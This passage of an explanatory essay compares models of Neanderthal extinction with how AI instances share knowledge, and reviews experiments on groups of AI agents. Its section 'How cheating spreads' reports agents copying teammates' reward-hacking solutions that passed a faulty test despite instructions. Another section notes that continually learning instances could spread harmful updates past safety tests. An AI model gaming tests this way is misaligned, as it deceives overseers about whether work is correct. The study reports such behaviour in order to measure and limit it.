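In *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025) give climate a larger role. In their simulation of Spain and Portugal, Neanderthals lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining when Homo sapiens arrived. A severe cold period had probably hastened their extinction. The simulation also allowed the two species to interbreed where they met, with a genetic mixture of 2 to 6 percent.

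This doesn't necessarily contradict the Europe-wide results, in which climate could remove Neanderthals from a region without ending the species. But in those simulations Neanderthals retreated towards the west and south, while in Shao and colleagues' results they declined in the far southwest before any newcomers reached it.

The two teams also started from different assumptions. Shao and colleagues gave each species its own climate preferences, based on 99 Middle Paleolithic sites and 66 early Aurignacian ones. Any difference in how people coped with climate, including help from neighbours, is therefore already in the model's data. They also assumed that thinly populated land attracts fewer migrants, because people there have less mutual support. Because they assumed that having neighbours helps, their results can't be used as evidence that it does.

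### When population and culture raise each other

In the simulations above, people don't invent anything that changes how much food they can get. Other researchers have modelled a feedback in which more people maintain more skills, and those skills let them feed more people. William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki applied this idea to Neanderthals in 2016. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) develops a later version in which both species have identical abilities.

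Let N₁ be the density of Neanderthals and N₂ the density of Homo sapiens. Leaving out migration, the growth of the Neanderthal population is:

rN₁(1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/M)

Here *r* is the fastest possible growth rate, *M* is the density that the land can support with the skills people have, and *b* measures competition between the species. Kumata and colleagues set *b* at 0.5, so one additional Homo sapiens reduces Neanderthal growth half as much as one additional Neanderthal would. The formula for Homo sapiens is the same with the two species swapped.

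The feedback comes from *M*. In the main example, *M* is 20 for a species with few skilled people and jumps to 50 when the density of skilled people passes 13. Half of the population is skilled, so the jump requires a total density of 26. Only the ratios between these numbers matter, so they are not estimates of how many people lived in Europe.

Suppose Neanderthals live alone at a density of 20 and a few Homo sapiens arrive. The Neanderthals count as only 10 against the newcomers' limit of 20, so the newcomers increase until both species settle at a density of 13.3. Neither can reach a density of 26 from there without help, so they coexist with simple technology.

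Once Homo sapiens passes 26 in one place, its limit rises to 50 and its population grows towards that. At a density of 50, Homo sapiens counts as 25 towards the Neanderthals' limit, which is still 20, so the Neanderthals decline until they disappear. The model's stable states therefore include one in which both species live at low density with few skills, and another in which one species lives alone at high density with many. The two species could also live together at high density if both had many skilled people, but Kumata and colleagues studied only the case in which Homo sapiens replaces Neanderthals.

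Kumata and colleagues start each simulation with Homo sapiens already at high density in one area, so the model doesn't explain how Homo sapiens reached that density. Because the species are otherwise identical, if Neanderthals had started at high density instead, they would have replaced Homo sapiens. A larger network in Africa or western Asia might have raised the density of Homo sapiens, but so might richer land or luck.

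#### People get through, but culture gets stuck

Homo sapiens then spreads across the simulated map in two waves. A fast wave brings a low-density population into Neanderthal territory. A slower wave follows, with high population density and advanced skills, and Neanderthals die out when it arrives. In an example from Kumata and colleagues, the fast wave travels 0.96 kilometres a year and the slow one travels 0.20. The two species would then coexist for about 3,900 years at a place 1,000 kilometres from the starting point. That resembles the real overlap in Europe, but they chose the values only to illustrate the model.

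Kumata and colleagues modelled two large habitats joined only by a narrow corridor. The wave of people always got through. The cultural wave moved normally inside the corridor but slowed or stopped at the exit, where people spread out sideways into the new habitat. As their density fell, each place had fewer skilled people, too few to support the larger population.

With the same illustrative values, a corridor about 44 kilometres wide delayed the cultural wave for roughly 1,100 years, and one 29 kilometres wide stopped it. Bottlenecks block skills more easily when the skills are harder to maintain. Raising the required density of skilled people from 13 to 14 slowed the wave to 0.12 kilometres a year, and a corridor 80 kilometres wide could then stop it.

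Kumata and colleagues suggest two places where this may have happened. People in the Levant developed a way of making bladelets (small, narrow stone blades) that reached the Sinai Peninsula but not northeastern Africa. Early Aurignacian bladelets are also rare and disputed in Spain south of the Ebro basin, beyond the northern mountains. However, archaeologists still disagree about the dates of the Spanish sites. The model may also exaggerate the effect, because nobody can cross its barriers, while some people do cross real mountains and deserts.

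This model is closer to the original network hypothesis than the Cantabrian simulation, because skills matter in it. But its central assumption is that denser populations keep more skills, whereas the six comparisons of recent foragers found no effect of population size on technology. The sudden jump in carrying capacity is also a strong assumption. If each new skill added only a little food, there might be no separate high-density state, and a small lead would matter much less.

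### Trade and specialisation

Exchange could also have increased the food supply without any new inventions. In 2005, the economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren proposed a model in which Homo sapiens traded and specialised while Neanderthals did not. In their model, this difference could be enough for Homo sapiens to displace Neanderthals, even if individual Homo sapiens were no better at hunting or anything else.

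Suppose a group has ten good hunters and ten poor ones, and each person needs one garment in a given period. In that time, a good hunter can get six units of meat and a poor hunter two, or either can make two garments. If everyone makes their own garment, they each have half their time left for hunting, so the good hunters get three units each and the poor hunters one, for a total of 40. If the poor hunters make all 20 garments and the good hunters only hunt, the group gets 60 units of meat.

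The group now has 50 percent more meat without anyone becoming more skilled. In the economists' model, more meat lets people raise more children, and the growing Homo sapiens population then takes more of the prey that both species hunt. Neanderthals get less food and decline, even if the two species never fight or meet.

The calculation depends on people having different abilities and trusting one another enough to exchange what they make. A wider network could increase the benefit of specialisation, since a skilled craftsperson would have more people to supply. But a single camp could achieve much of the gain without long-distance contact, so the model is more about how people divided their work than about how many other bands they knew.

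The main weakness is the assumption that Neanderthals did not specialise. If they shared meat and some of them spent more time on hides or birch pitch, they would have had some of the same benefit. We have no good measure of how much either species specialised. Exchange among recent foragers also did not always work as the model assumes. Hxaro partners, for example, did not exchange food. The model shows that a difference in exchange could have decided which species survived, but it does not show that the difference existed.

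### Can population explain an extinction by itself?

Philosophers of science have objected to treating a small or scattered population as a cause separate from competition and the environment. A population is small because few children are born or many people die, and those rates depend on food, climate, disease, skill and rivals. If Neanderthal bands lived 100 kilometres apart, it could be because prey was scarce, their way of hunting needed a lot of land, or Homo sapiens had taken the valleys between them. Saying that they died out because they were isolated leaves all these possibilities open.

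The same problem affects the claim that Homo sapiens had no advantage. In the Cantabrian simulations, Neanderthals were in serious danger only when Homo sapiens became numerous. The real newcomers could have reached the same population density in two ways. They may have hunted more efficiently, which would be an advantage that acted through their numbers, or more people may have kept arriving from richer land, in which case they may have had no advantage as individuals.

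This question also arises for models that rely only on migration. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that small, repeated arrivals of Homo sapiens could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA through interbreeding, without any need for competition over food. But the process takes 10,000 to 30,000 years, longer than the two species seem to have overlapped in Europe. It also requires a steady supply of newcomers, which needs an explanation.

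The simulations are still useful despite this objection. Researchers can change the mobility of simulated Neanderthals while keeping prey, climate and Homo sapiens the same, which separates causes that are mixed together in the archaeological record. The results are good evidence that isolation could have made extinction more likely, but it is harder to show that it did, because in real life these factors change together. For example, a cold period that scatters the herds makes people travel further for food, and it may also leave fewer neighbours to visit.

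Better dates could help separate some of these causes. If Neanderthal sites in a region became fewer and further apart before Homo sapiens arrived, competition with them can't have started the decline there. If the gaps appeared only afterwards, Homo sapiens may have caused the isolation. Radiocarbon dates from this period are often uncertain by several centuries or more, so in many regions archaeologists can't yet tell whether the gaps or Homo sapiens came first.

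## How AI instances can share what they learn

An AI instance is one running copy of an AI model. Many instances can run from the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. If connections gave Homo sapiens an edge over equally clever Neanderthals, AI instances that exchange knowledge faster than people might gain a similar edge, even if no single instance were smarter than a person. The claim about Homo sapiens comes from the network hypothesis, and the evidence for it from Ice Age Europe is thin. The claim that AI instances can share knowledge in ways people can't doesn't depend on Neanderthals and is easier to check.

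### Bostrom, Hinton and Patel

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "collective superintelligence", a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, such a system is best at work that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Bostrom also listed advantages of digital minds. People could duplicate them freely, some kinds could share memories, and their components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons.

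In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained that such copying is possible because digital computers can run exactly the same model on different machines, though this requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. In a lecture in June 2025, he added that copies can study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weights. He thinks this makes them "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information (University of Bristol, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*).

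The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied these ideas to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A company of AI workers could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, with all their skills. A central model could then absorb what the copies had learned. Patel quotes Henrich on collective brains and argues that such firms would have two advantages in cultural evolution, "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". The essay is about future systems that can do almost any human job, and Patel was only 25 percent sure that it roughly described how firms using them would work.

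### Copying weights

Copying a model's weights transfers everything it learned in training, including skills that nobody could write down. A model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each would take 80 seconds to cross a link that carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) a second. Linguists estimate that speech carries roughly 39 bits a second, so a person could convey about 3,100 bits in the same 80 seconds and would need about 6,500 years to convey all 8 trillion.

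Real transfers can be faster or much slower than this. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that sent new weights for models of up to a trillion parameters from 256 processors to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. Each processor sent its share directly to the ones that needed it, so the system could use many links at once. Existing systems could take tens or hundreds of seconds. *Laminar* (2025) reports that packing a 4-gigabyte piece of a smaller model for storage took about 8 seconds and an ordinary network added 10 to 20 more, although a 100-gigabit link could in theory carry that piece in a third of a second.

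Developers routinely use this channel in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its successes shape the next version. Some processors run copies that attempt the tasks, while others adjust the weights and send out the new version. *When Shards Fly* (2026) examines an arrangement in which everything pauses until the slowest copy has the new weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that keeps training during the transfer. Its running copies must still clear their working memory when new weights arrive, because that memory would otherwise mix the results of two versions.

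Faster processors won't necessarily make sharing faster. *WeightBridge* (2026) notes that processors are improving more quickly than the links between them, and that newer designs have more weights to transfer per unit of computation.

### Combining training updates

Copying weights spreads what one model has learned. To combine what several copies have learned, developers average the weight changes calculated from each copy's data. Suppose four copies start with identical weights and train on different text. For one weight, the calculated changes are +0.04, −0.02, +0.01 and +0.05. All four copies apply the average, +0.02. They stay identical, and each learns from the text used to train the others.

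Storing a change for every weight takes about as much space as storing the weights themselves. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time. Developers already train large models through such exchanges.

Averaging is a poor way to spread a rare discovery. If one copy in a thousand finds something useful and the other copies' data produce no change, the average change is a thousandth of what that copy's data would produce alone. Henrich's learners, by contrast, look for the best person and ignore everyone else. A developer can make up for this dilution by training repeatedly on the discovery, but someone first has to recognise its value.

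Copies that have trained separately for a long time are also hard to average, because the same skill may depend on different weights in each. Distillation avoids this problem by training one model to imitate the predictions of others. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) improved the speech recognition of a widely used commercial system by compressing the knowledge of a group of models into one.

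#### Learning after release

Most of this sharing stops when a company releases a model. Developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*), so an instance that solves a difficult problem for one customer doesn't make the other instances any better at solving it. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* noted that companies were instead building in skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, before release.

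The exceptions are narrow. In June 2026, Patel described one in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits programmers accept. Patel knew of no model that learned different things in its weights for different users. One session contains too little data for current training methods to do this.

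Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights frozen. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists several, including privacy, the loss of older skills, and the risk that someone will deliberately feed the model bad data. A company would also need a way to test each update and undo it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic and calls the loss of older skills "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

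Researchers were making progress on this in late 2026. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a 27-billion-parameter model that can adjust its own weights. The researchers gave it a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. Repairing known damage is a much narrower test than learning an unfamiliar job, so the paper doesn't show that released models can learn as employees do.

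Patel describes another possible method, in which developers train the original model to make the same predictions as an instance that has just finished a long session. The lessons of that session would then be in the model's weights, which developers could copy to every other instance. Patel thinks released models might learn in a way like this by the end of 2027.

### Shared files and memory

Until then, released instances mainly have to use writing to share what they learn. One instance can save notes, code or instructions where others will find them. A 50,000-word manual takes up about 300 kilobytes and crosses a 100-gigabit link in 24 millionths of a second, while a person would need over five hours to read it aloud.

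This channel is already in wide use. Claude's "memory" of earlier chats, for example, is a database that the model can consult without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI is reportedly building a platform called Athena, on which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) write down rules about a company's data for other agents to reuse, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*.

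Patel doubts that notes can pass on new skills. He compares the process to students who each try a saxophone for the first time, write down what went wrong and give the notes to the next beginner. The comparison is too pessimistic for skills that a model mostly has already. An instance that can write good software may need only a page of notes to use an unfamiliar program. But it fits skills that take a lot of practice, which matter most in Henrich's model.

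### Messages

Instances can also write to one another directly while they work. An instance that writes 75 words a second, about 30 times as fast as most people talk, sends about 1,200 bits a second if each word carries as much information as a spoken one. Sending 8 trillion bits at that speed would take more than 200 years, so messaging is far slower than copying weights. But it is the only one of these channels that works well between models from rival companies, which don't share their weights or private files.

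In late 2026, agents mostly send each other ordinary text. Patel predicts in his essay on firms that future models will directly exchange their internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. He expects this to prevent nearly all misunderstandings. But he suggests in a footnote that it may be better to keep using words or other symbols, because compressing a thought into a short message makes the sender work out what is important.

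### Why more bits need not mean more knowledge

The comparison between 80 seconds and 6,500 years is based on stored bits, so it exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Sending the same weights again takes another 8 trillion bits but gives the receiver no new knowledge. In the *fabric-lib* system, the training processors stored each weight in 16 bits and the receiving processors stored it in 8. The model still worked, so half of the original bits were not essential.

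Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its parameters amount to only 0.075 bits per training token. When the model reads, its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. At that rate, the 300-kilobyte manual would take up about 21 gigabytes in the working memory of each instance that read it, although the manual itself would be no more informative.

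A short message can also be more useful than a large file if the receiver knows how to use it. "The river crossing is flooded" takes about two seconds to say and could save a family several days of walking. The message can be this short because the speaker and listener already share a language and know the area. Copies of one model have even more in common, so short messages between them might convey a lot. But this overlap also means that one copy often has little new information to send another.

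### What near-identical copies add

When a developer copies weights exactly, no copy falls short of the original or differs from it, so α and β in Henrich's formula are both zero. AI models therefore have no critical population, and having few copies can't make them lose skills the way Henrich thought the Tasmanians did. But the formula also gives no improvement, however many copies there are, because an exact copy can't surpass the original. To improve, AI instances need other sources of variation, such as different tasks, different data, or randomness in how a model generates each word.

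A large group helps less when everyone in it makes the same mistakes. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* recounts how Francis Galton averaged people's guesses of an ox's weight at a county fair and found that the result was within 1 percent of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. If every guess had been 50 kilograms too high, the average would also have been 50 kilograms too high.

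The formula for pooled harvests also applies to errors. If the errors of any two instances have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the answers of a thousand instances reduces the error variance to 50.05 percent of that of a single instance. Averaging the answers of just two instances with independent errors would reduce it slightly more, to 50 percent.

| Correlation between errors | 10 instances are worth | 1,000 instances are worth | 1 million instances are worth |
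|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 independent ones | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Copies are more useful when only the best attempt counts, for example when many instances try to prove a theorem and a program can check each proof. Suppose each instance's result is the sum of a part that all copies share and a part of its own. If the copies' results have a correlation of 0.5, the individual parts have 71 percent of the full spread. On Henrich's assumptions, the best of a thousand independent instances would be 6.9β above the average, and the best of a thousand such copies would be 4.9β above it, still a large gain. With a correlation of 0.99, the gain would fall to 0.69β, no more than two independent instances would provide. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about people looking for a fact on the internet. Ten searchers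 would be only a bit faster than one, depending on how much their performance varied.

Differences in experience can supply some of the variation that instances with the same weights lack. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which sticklebacks had to find their way to food and then swim through a small hole to reach it. Shoals with some fish trained in the first step and others trained in the second did better than shoals in which the trained fish all knew the same step. Instances could combine their experience in a similar way if they had worked on different problems.

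Sharing everything at once could remove these differences too early. If a company's instances adopted each new method immediately, they might neglect the alternatives, as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups did. The company could avoid this by keeping some groups of instances apart for a while or by training several different models, a kind of control that foragers did not have over their networks.

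#### Shared weaknesses

Near-identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A misleading document that fools one instance will probably fool the others, much as a drought across the whole Kalahari would leave every hxaro partner hungry. Patel expects a firm run by copies to avoid the usual conflicts between managers and employees, because all the copies would pursue the same aims. But if those aims were wrong, there would be no colleague with different aims to object.

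Developers currently freeze a model's weights before testing it, so people use the same version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model which kept learning could drift from the version that passed the tests. If its instances also shared their updates, a harmful change could reach all of them before anyone noticed. A repair could spread just as quickly, so the amount of harm would depend largely on how soon the developer found the fault.

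### People are not isolated Neanderthals

The comparison with the Paleolithic is weakest when applied to humans today. Neanderthals may have had a few hundred people within reach, but billions of people can now contact one another by phone and internet and read what earlier generations wrote. Much of AI models' knowledge comes from those writings. Many people also use the same AI systems, so they can learn about a discovery when an instance explains it in words.

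A model of this situation suggests that people would benefit from a shared AI system but shouldn't rely on it completely. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, 100 simulated people can invent something for 10 units of effort, copy it from a neighbour for 5, or get it from an algorithm for 1. The algorithm has a record of every invention so far and recommends the best one that the person is ready to learn. The average payoff was highest when people had about one neighbour each and used the algorithm about 70 percent of the time. It was never best to rely on the algorithm entirely or to ignore it. The algorithm in the model makes no mistakes, so the results probably overstate how much people should depend on real systems.

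AI instances are also divided into separate populations, because rival companies run them from different weights and have good reasons not to share those weights. Patel expects AI firms to grow very large because sharing is much easier within a firm than between firms, but he thinks they would still need markets to find out whether their plans were working.

Neanderthals and Homo sapiens lived off the same land and animals, and in simulations of Ice Age Europe one species declined as the other took up more of that land. AI instances need chips and electricity, and for now people decide how many of them run and what they may share. A better network alone would therefore not let AI instances replace people as in those simulations. It could still let a company with many instances outperform one that employs only people, particularly in skills that are hard to put into words, because a developer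 can copy such skills to a new instance in seconds while people have to learn them by practice.

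## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Released AI instances mostly use writing to share what they learn, so researchers can test groups of them much as Derex and Boyd tested students. They give a group a task, control whose work each member can see, and compare the results. Some of these groups do far better than the same number of agents working separately, but others do worse than a single agent. Cheating by one member can also spread to others in the group.

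### Combining items in a game

An early experiment used Little Alchemy 2, a computer game in which players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine items to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water. The game has 720 items. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had groups of six GPT-3.5 agents play for 200 steps. In fully connected groups, each agent's prompt listed the combinations that all the others had tried. The other groups started as three pairs, and agents sometimes spent 50 steps visiting another pair, much like the students in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

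At first the type of network made no difference, because the agents often failed to copy an item even when a neighbour's recipe for it was in their prompt. Nisioti and colleagues then changed the rules so that any item an agent made also appeared in its neighbours' collections. After that, the groups with changing networks made more items than the fully connected ones.

The result therefore agrees with the human experiments only because the researchers built perfect copying into the experiment. GPT-3.5 on its own also did no better than a program that combined items at random. The experiment is now useful mainly as a reminder that a network can't help agents that don't use what they see.

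### Rules about what to share

A fixed network determines who hears from whom, but doesn't determine what information they share. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) looked for better sharing rules in a version of the same game, with ten agents and 150 steps. Most of their agents were simple simulated players rather than language models. These players favoured combinations that seemed likely to make many others possible, as people tend to do.

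An agent could share its memory of a combination, which recorded the two ingredients and either the resulting item or that the combination had failed. The recipient could use the items in that memory for one step but kept only items it made itself. An agent could receive at most 20 memories per step. The group's score was the number of different items that at least one agent had made.

Each set of sharing rules was a short computer program that could check what every agent knew before deciding what to send to whom. The researchers started with five standard arrangements, ranging from no sharing to constant random sharing. A language model then wrote new programs and revised successful ones, and the researchers scored each program over 30 games. They ran this search five times, for 200 rounds each time.

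The standard arrangements, including the one with no sharing, produced 66 to 70 items on average, so ordinary networks hardly helped. The winning programs from the five searches beat the best standard arrangement by 33 percent on average, and the most successful one beat it by 37 percent. Colas and colleagues also tried a wider set of fixed networks, including one modelled on the nested camps of foragers, but none did nearly as well as the winning programs.

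The successful programs tended to send recent discoveries and rare items. Some divided the agents into specialised groups that shared mostly among themselves at first and more widely later, as Derex and Boyd's partially connected students did. To test whether this timing was enough, the researchers repeated the sharing schedules of 100 of the best programs but chose the memories to share at random. The average score fell from 88 items to 67, about the same as with no sharing.

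In this game, choosing the right information mattered more than the pattern of contacts. No forager could have followed these rules exactly, because the programs had access to all the information that every agent held. But people do something similar when they ask a particular neighbour about a particular problem, so models in which information flows along fixed links may underestimate what a human network can do. The programs also raised the scores of groups of language models, but only by 16 percent.

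### One agent or several

Ten agents usually do about ten times as much computation as one, so a group can outperform a single agent simply because it has done more work. Researchers can correct for this by limiting the total number of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and several kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required connecting several facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest.

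Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If one agent already has all the relevant information, a message summarising it can't add information about the answer and may omit some. The theorem assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its information. In practice, agents can lose track of a long text, and splitting up the work can then help. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by treating each step as a separate job.

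The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that have different information. A forager who has visited the next valley knows things that others couldn't work out by reasoning alone, and so does an agent that has run a different experiment. The network hypothesis is mostly about sharing this kind of knowledge, so tests in which everyone starts with the same information are a poor guide to it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of small team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning rounds.

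| Task | Single agent's average score | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent across all the tests. Teams did well in finance because one agent could study the news while another read company filings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, so teams used much of their budget on messages about work that one agent could have done directly. Teams also tended to do worse than single agents when they succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time on their own.

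Most of the gain in finance did not require the agents to learn from one another. When they worked separately and a program simply joined their results, they scored 57 percent higher than a single agent. Adding an agent to coordinate them raised the gain to 81 percent.

Kim and colleagues used models from GPT-5's generation and earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance two models lose when each has information that the other needs. Across 11 models and 32 tasks, the loss was smaller for more capable models. Typically, agents made claims without checking them, failed to ask what their partner knew, and accepted an answer without reworking it. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they also solve more problems alone, so a team has less to add.

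### Sharing or extra computation

The clearest way to measure the value of sharing is to compare agents that communicate with the same number of agents that don't. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the games too easily to show a difference.

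Teams of five agents that shared a log of their findings solved 8.0 percent of the games on average. When five agents worked separately, at least one of them solved the game only 2.2 percent of the time. Matching the team's success rate took 33 separate agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens, so extra computation can't explain the team's advantage.

Two of the 25 games account for most of the gain. In one, the success rate rose from 40 to 100 percent. In the other, single agents failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves succeeded at most 10 percent of the time in that game, so extra moves did not make up for the lack of sharing. Across all the games, communication helped agents get further in 18 and hindered them in seven.

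Sharing was harmful when resources were scarce. Park and colleagues gave each of the five agents only a fifth of the usual moves in two games that teams normally did well in, and the team then did worse than one agent with the full number. On a set of computing tasks that gave no reliable score along the way, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked separately. The researchers think that agents need a way to tell which partial solutions are worth adopting.

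In one team, the agents built on each other's ideas. The three agents had three hours to write a program that packed irregular shapes into as small a rectangle as possible. The first agent proposed placing each shape where it would touch as many others as possible, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent read the proposal and rebuilt the method without looking at the first agent's code. The third improved it by also counting contact with the walls. The team's final score was 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best agent working alone. The team was the best of 20 and the single agent the best of 60, so each score was the best result from 60 agents.

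### Many small teams

The benefits of sharing don't keep growing as a group gets larger. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 copies of a fairly small model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including a mathematical proof and the design of a strong, light structure. The copies either worked separately or formed ten teams of ten, each with its own forum. On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried one team of 100. A program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted.

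The ten teams beat the separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. They also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, by 8 to 30 percent. On two of those four tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

The explanation is closely related to Henrich's formula, because both depend on the best result among many. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best of 100 attempts will be about 2.51σ above the average, and the best of ten about 1.54σ above it. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are therefore:

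- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The formula predicts a gain of 13 percent, and the actual gain was 17 percent. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it would need an average above 92.1 to do better. Ten was not always the best team size, since two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score on this task.

Wang and colleagues think large teams settle on one solution too soon. Agents copied quickly, and in one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. The students in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups behaved in much the same way. But the evidence on very large teams is limited. Each team size above ten had only one to five runs, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so agents may have missed useful older ones.

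This experiment also doesn't test partial connectivity, because the teams never exchanged anything. It can't show whether visits between teams would have produced better results or made all ten converge.

### How cheating spreads

Agents copy whatever appears to work, so a network can transmit a bad habit as readily as a useful one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The agents had instructions not to use any trick to pass the test, and to stop and report a problem they couldn't solve.

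When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which a computer had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted program that cheated, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Learners in Henrich's model copy experts, but the cheats only looked like the most skilled programmers because the faulty test made the honest agents look like failures. Seeing honest teammates fail also had some effect on its own. Among agents that saw six teammates fail and none cheat, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those whose record was empty.

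Agents copied a cheat less often after it was rejected, because it no longer looked permitted, but some still copied it because it showed them how to pass the test. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats still cheated.

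Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent were cheating after three rounds.

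Exposure did not always lead to cheating. No agent cheated in networks that worked on a second problem. Cheating also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but when Vaid showed an accepted cheat to 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, all of them reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. A company could therefore limit the spread of cheating by choosing its model as well as its network. Vaid found slightly less cheating in networks where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, but tested too few networks to be confident of the difference.

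### From one task to many rounds

Nearly all these experiments measure how well a group solves one problem. Cumulative culture also depends on newcomers who adopt what a group has learned and build on it. Even in the longest experiment by Park and colleagues, which lasted 96 hours, the same four agents worked on the same task throughout. The experiments show that agents can improve on one another's discoveries within a project, but not that a population can keep doing so from one project to the next.

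One of Vaid's experiments did include a handover. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. It was good that this habit mostly disappeared, but notes might also fail to pass on a useful one.

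Other researchers are building systems meant to preserve findings for longer. *Agora* (2026) describes a lasting public memory for research agents that records who contributed what and includes a way to verify findings. It also mentions AgentRxiv, a server where groups of agents post reports for other groups to build on. Such systems are closer to cumulative culture than a forum that closes when the task ends.

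Keeping a full record of past attempts can also slow progress. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that research agents become more cautious as this record grows, until they stop improving. This happened to single agents and to agents working in parallel, and they started improving again when made to forget some of the record. Forgetting may do little harm here because the best current solution often already includes the useful ideas from earlier ones. The Tasmanians, by contrast, had no written copy of a skill to return to if everyone who knew it died.

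### Connected agents and connected people

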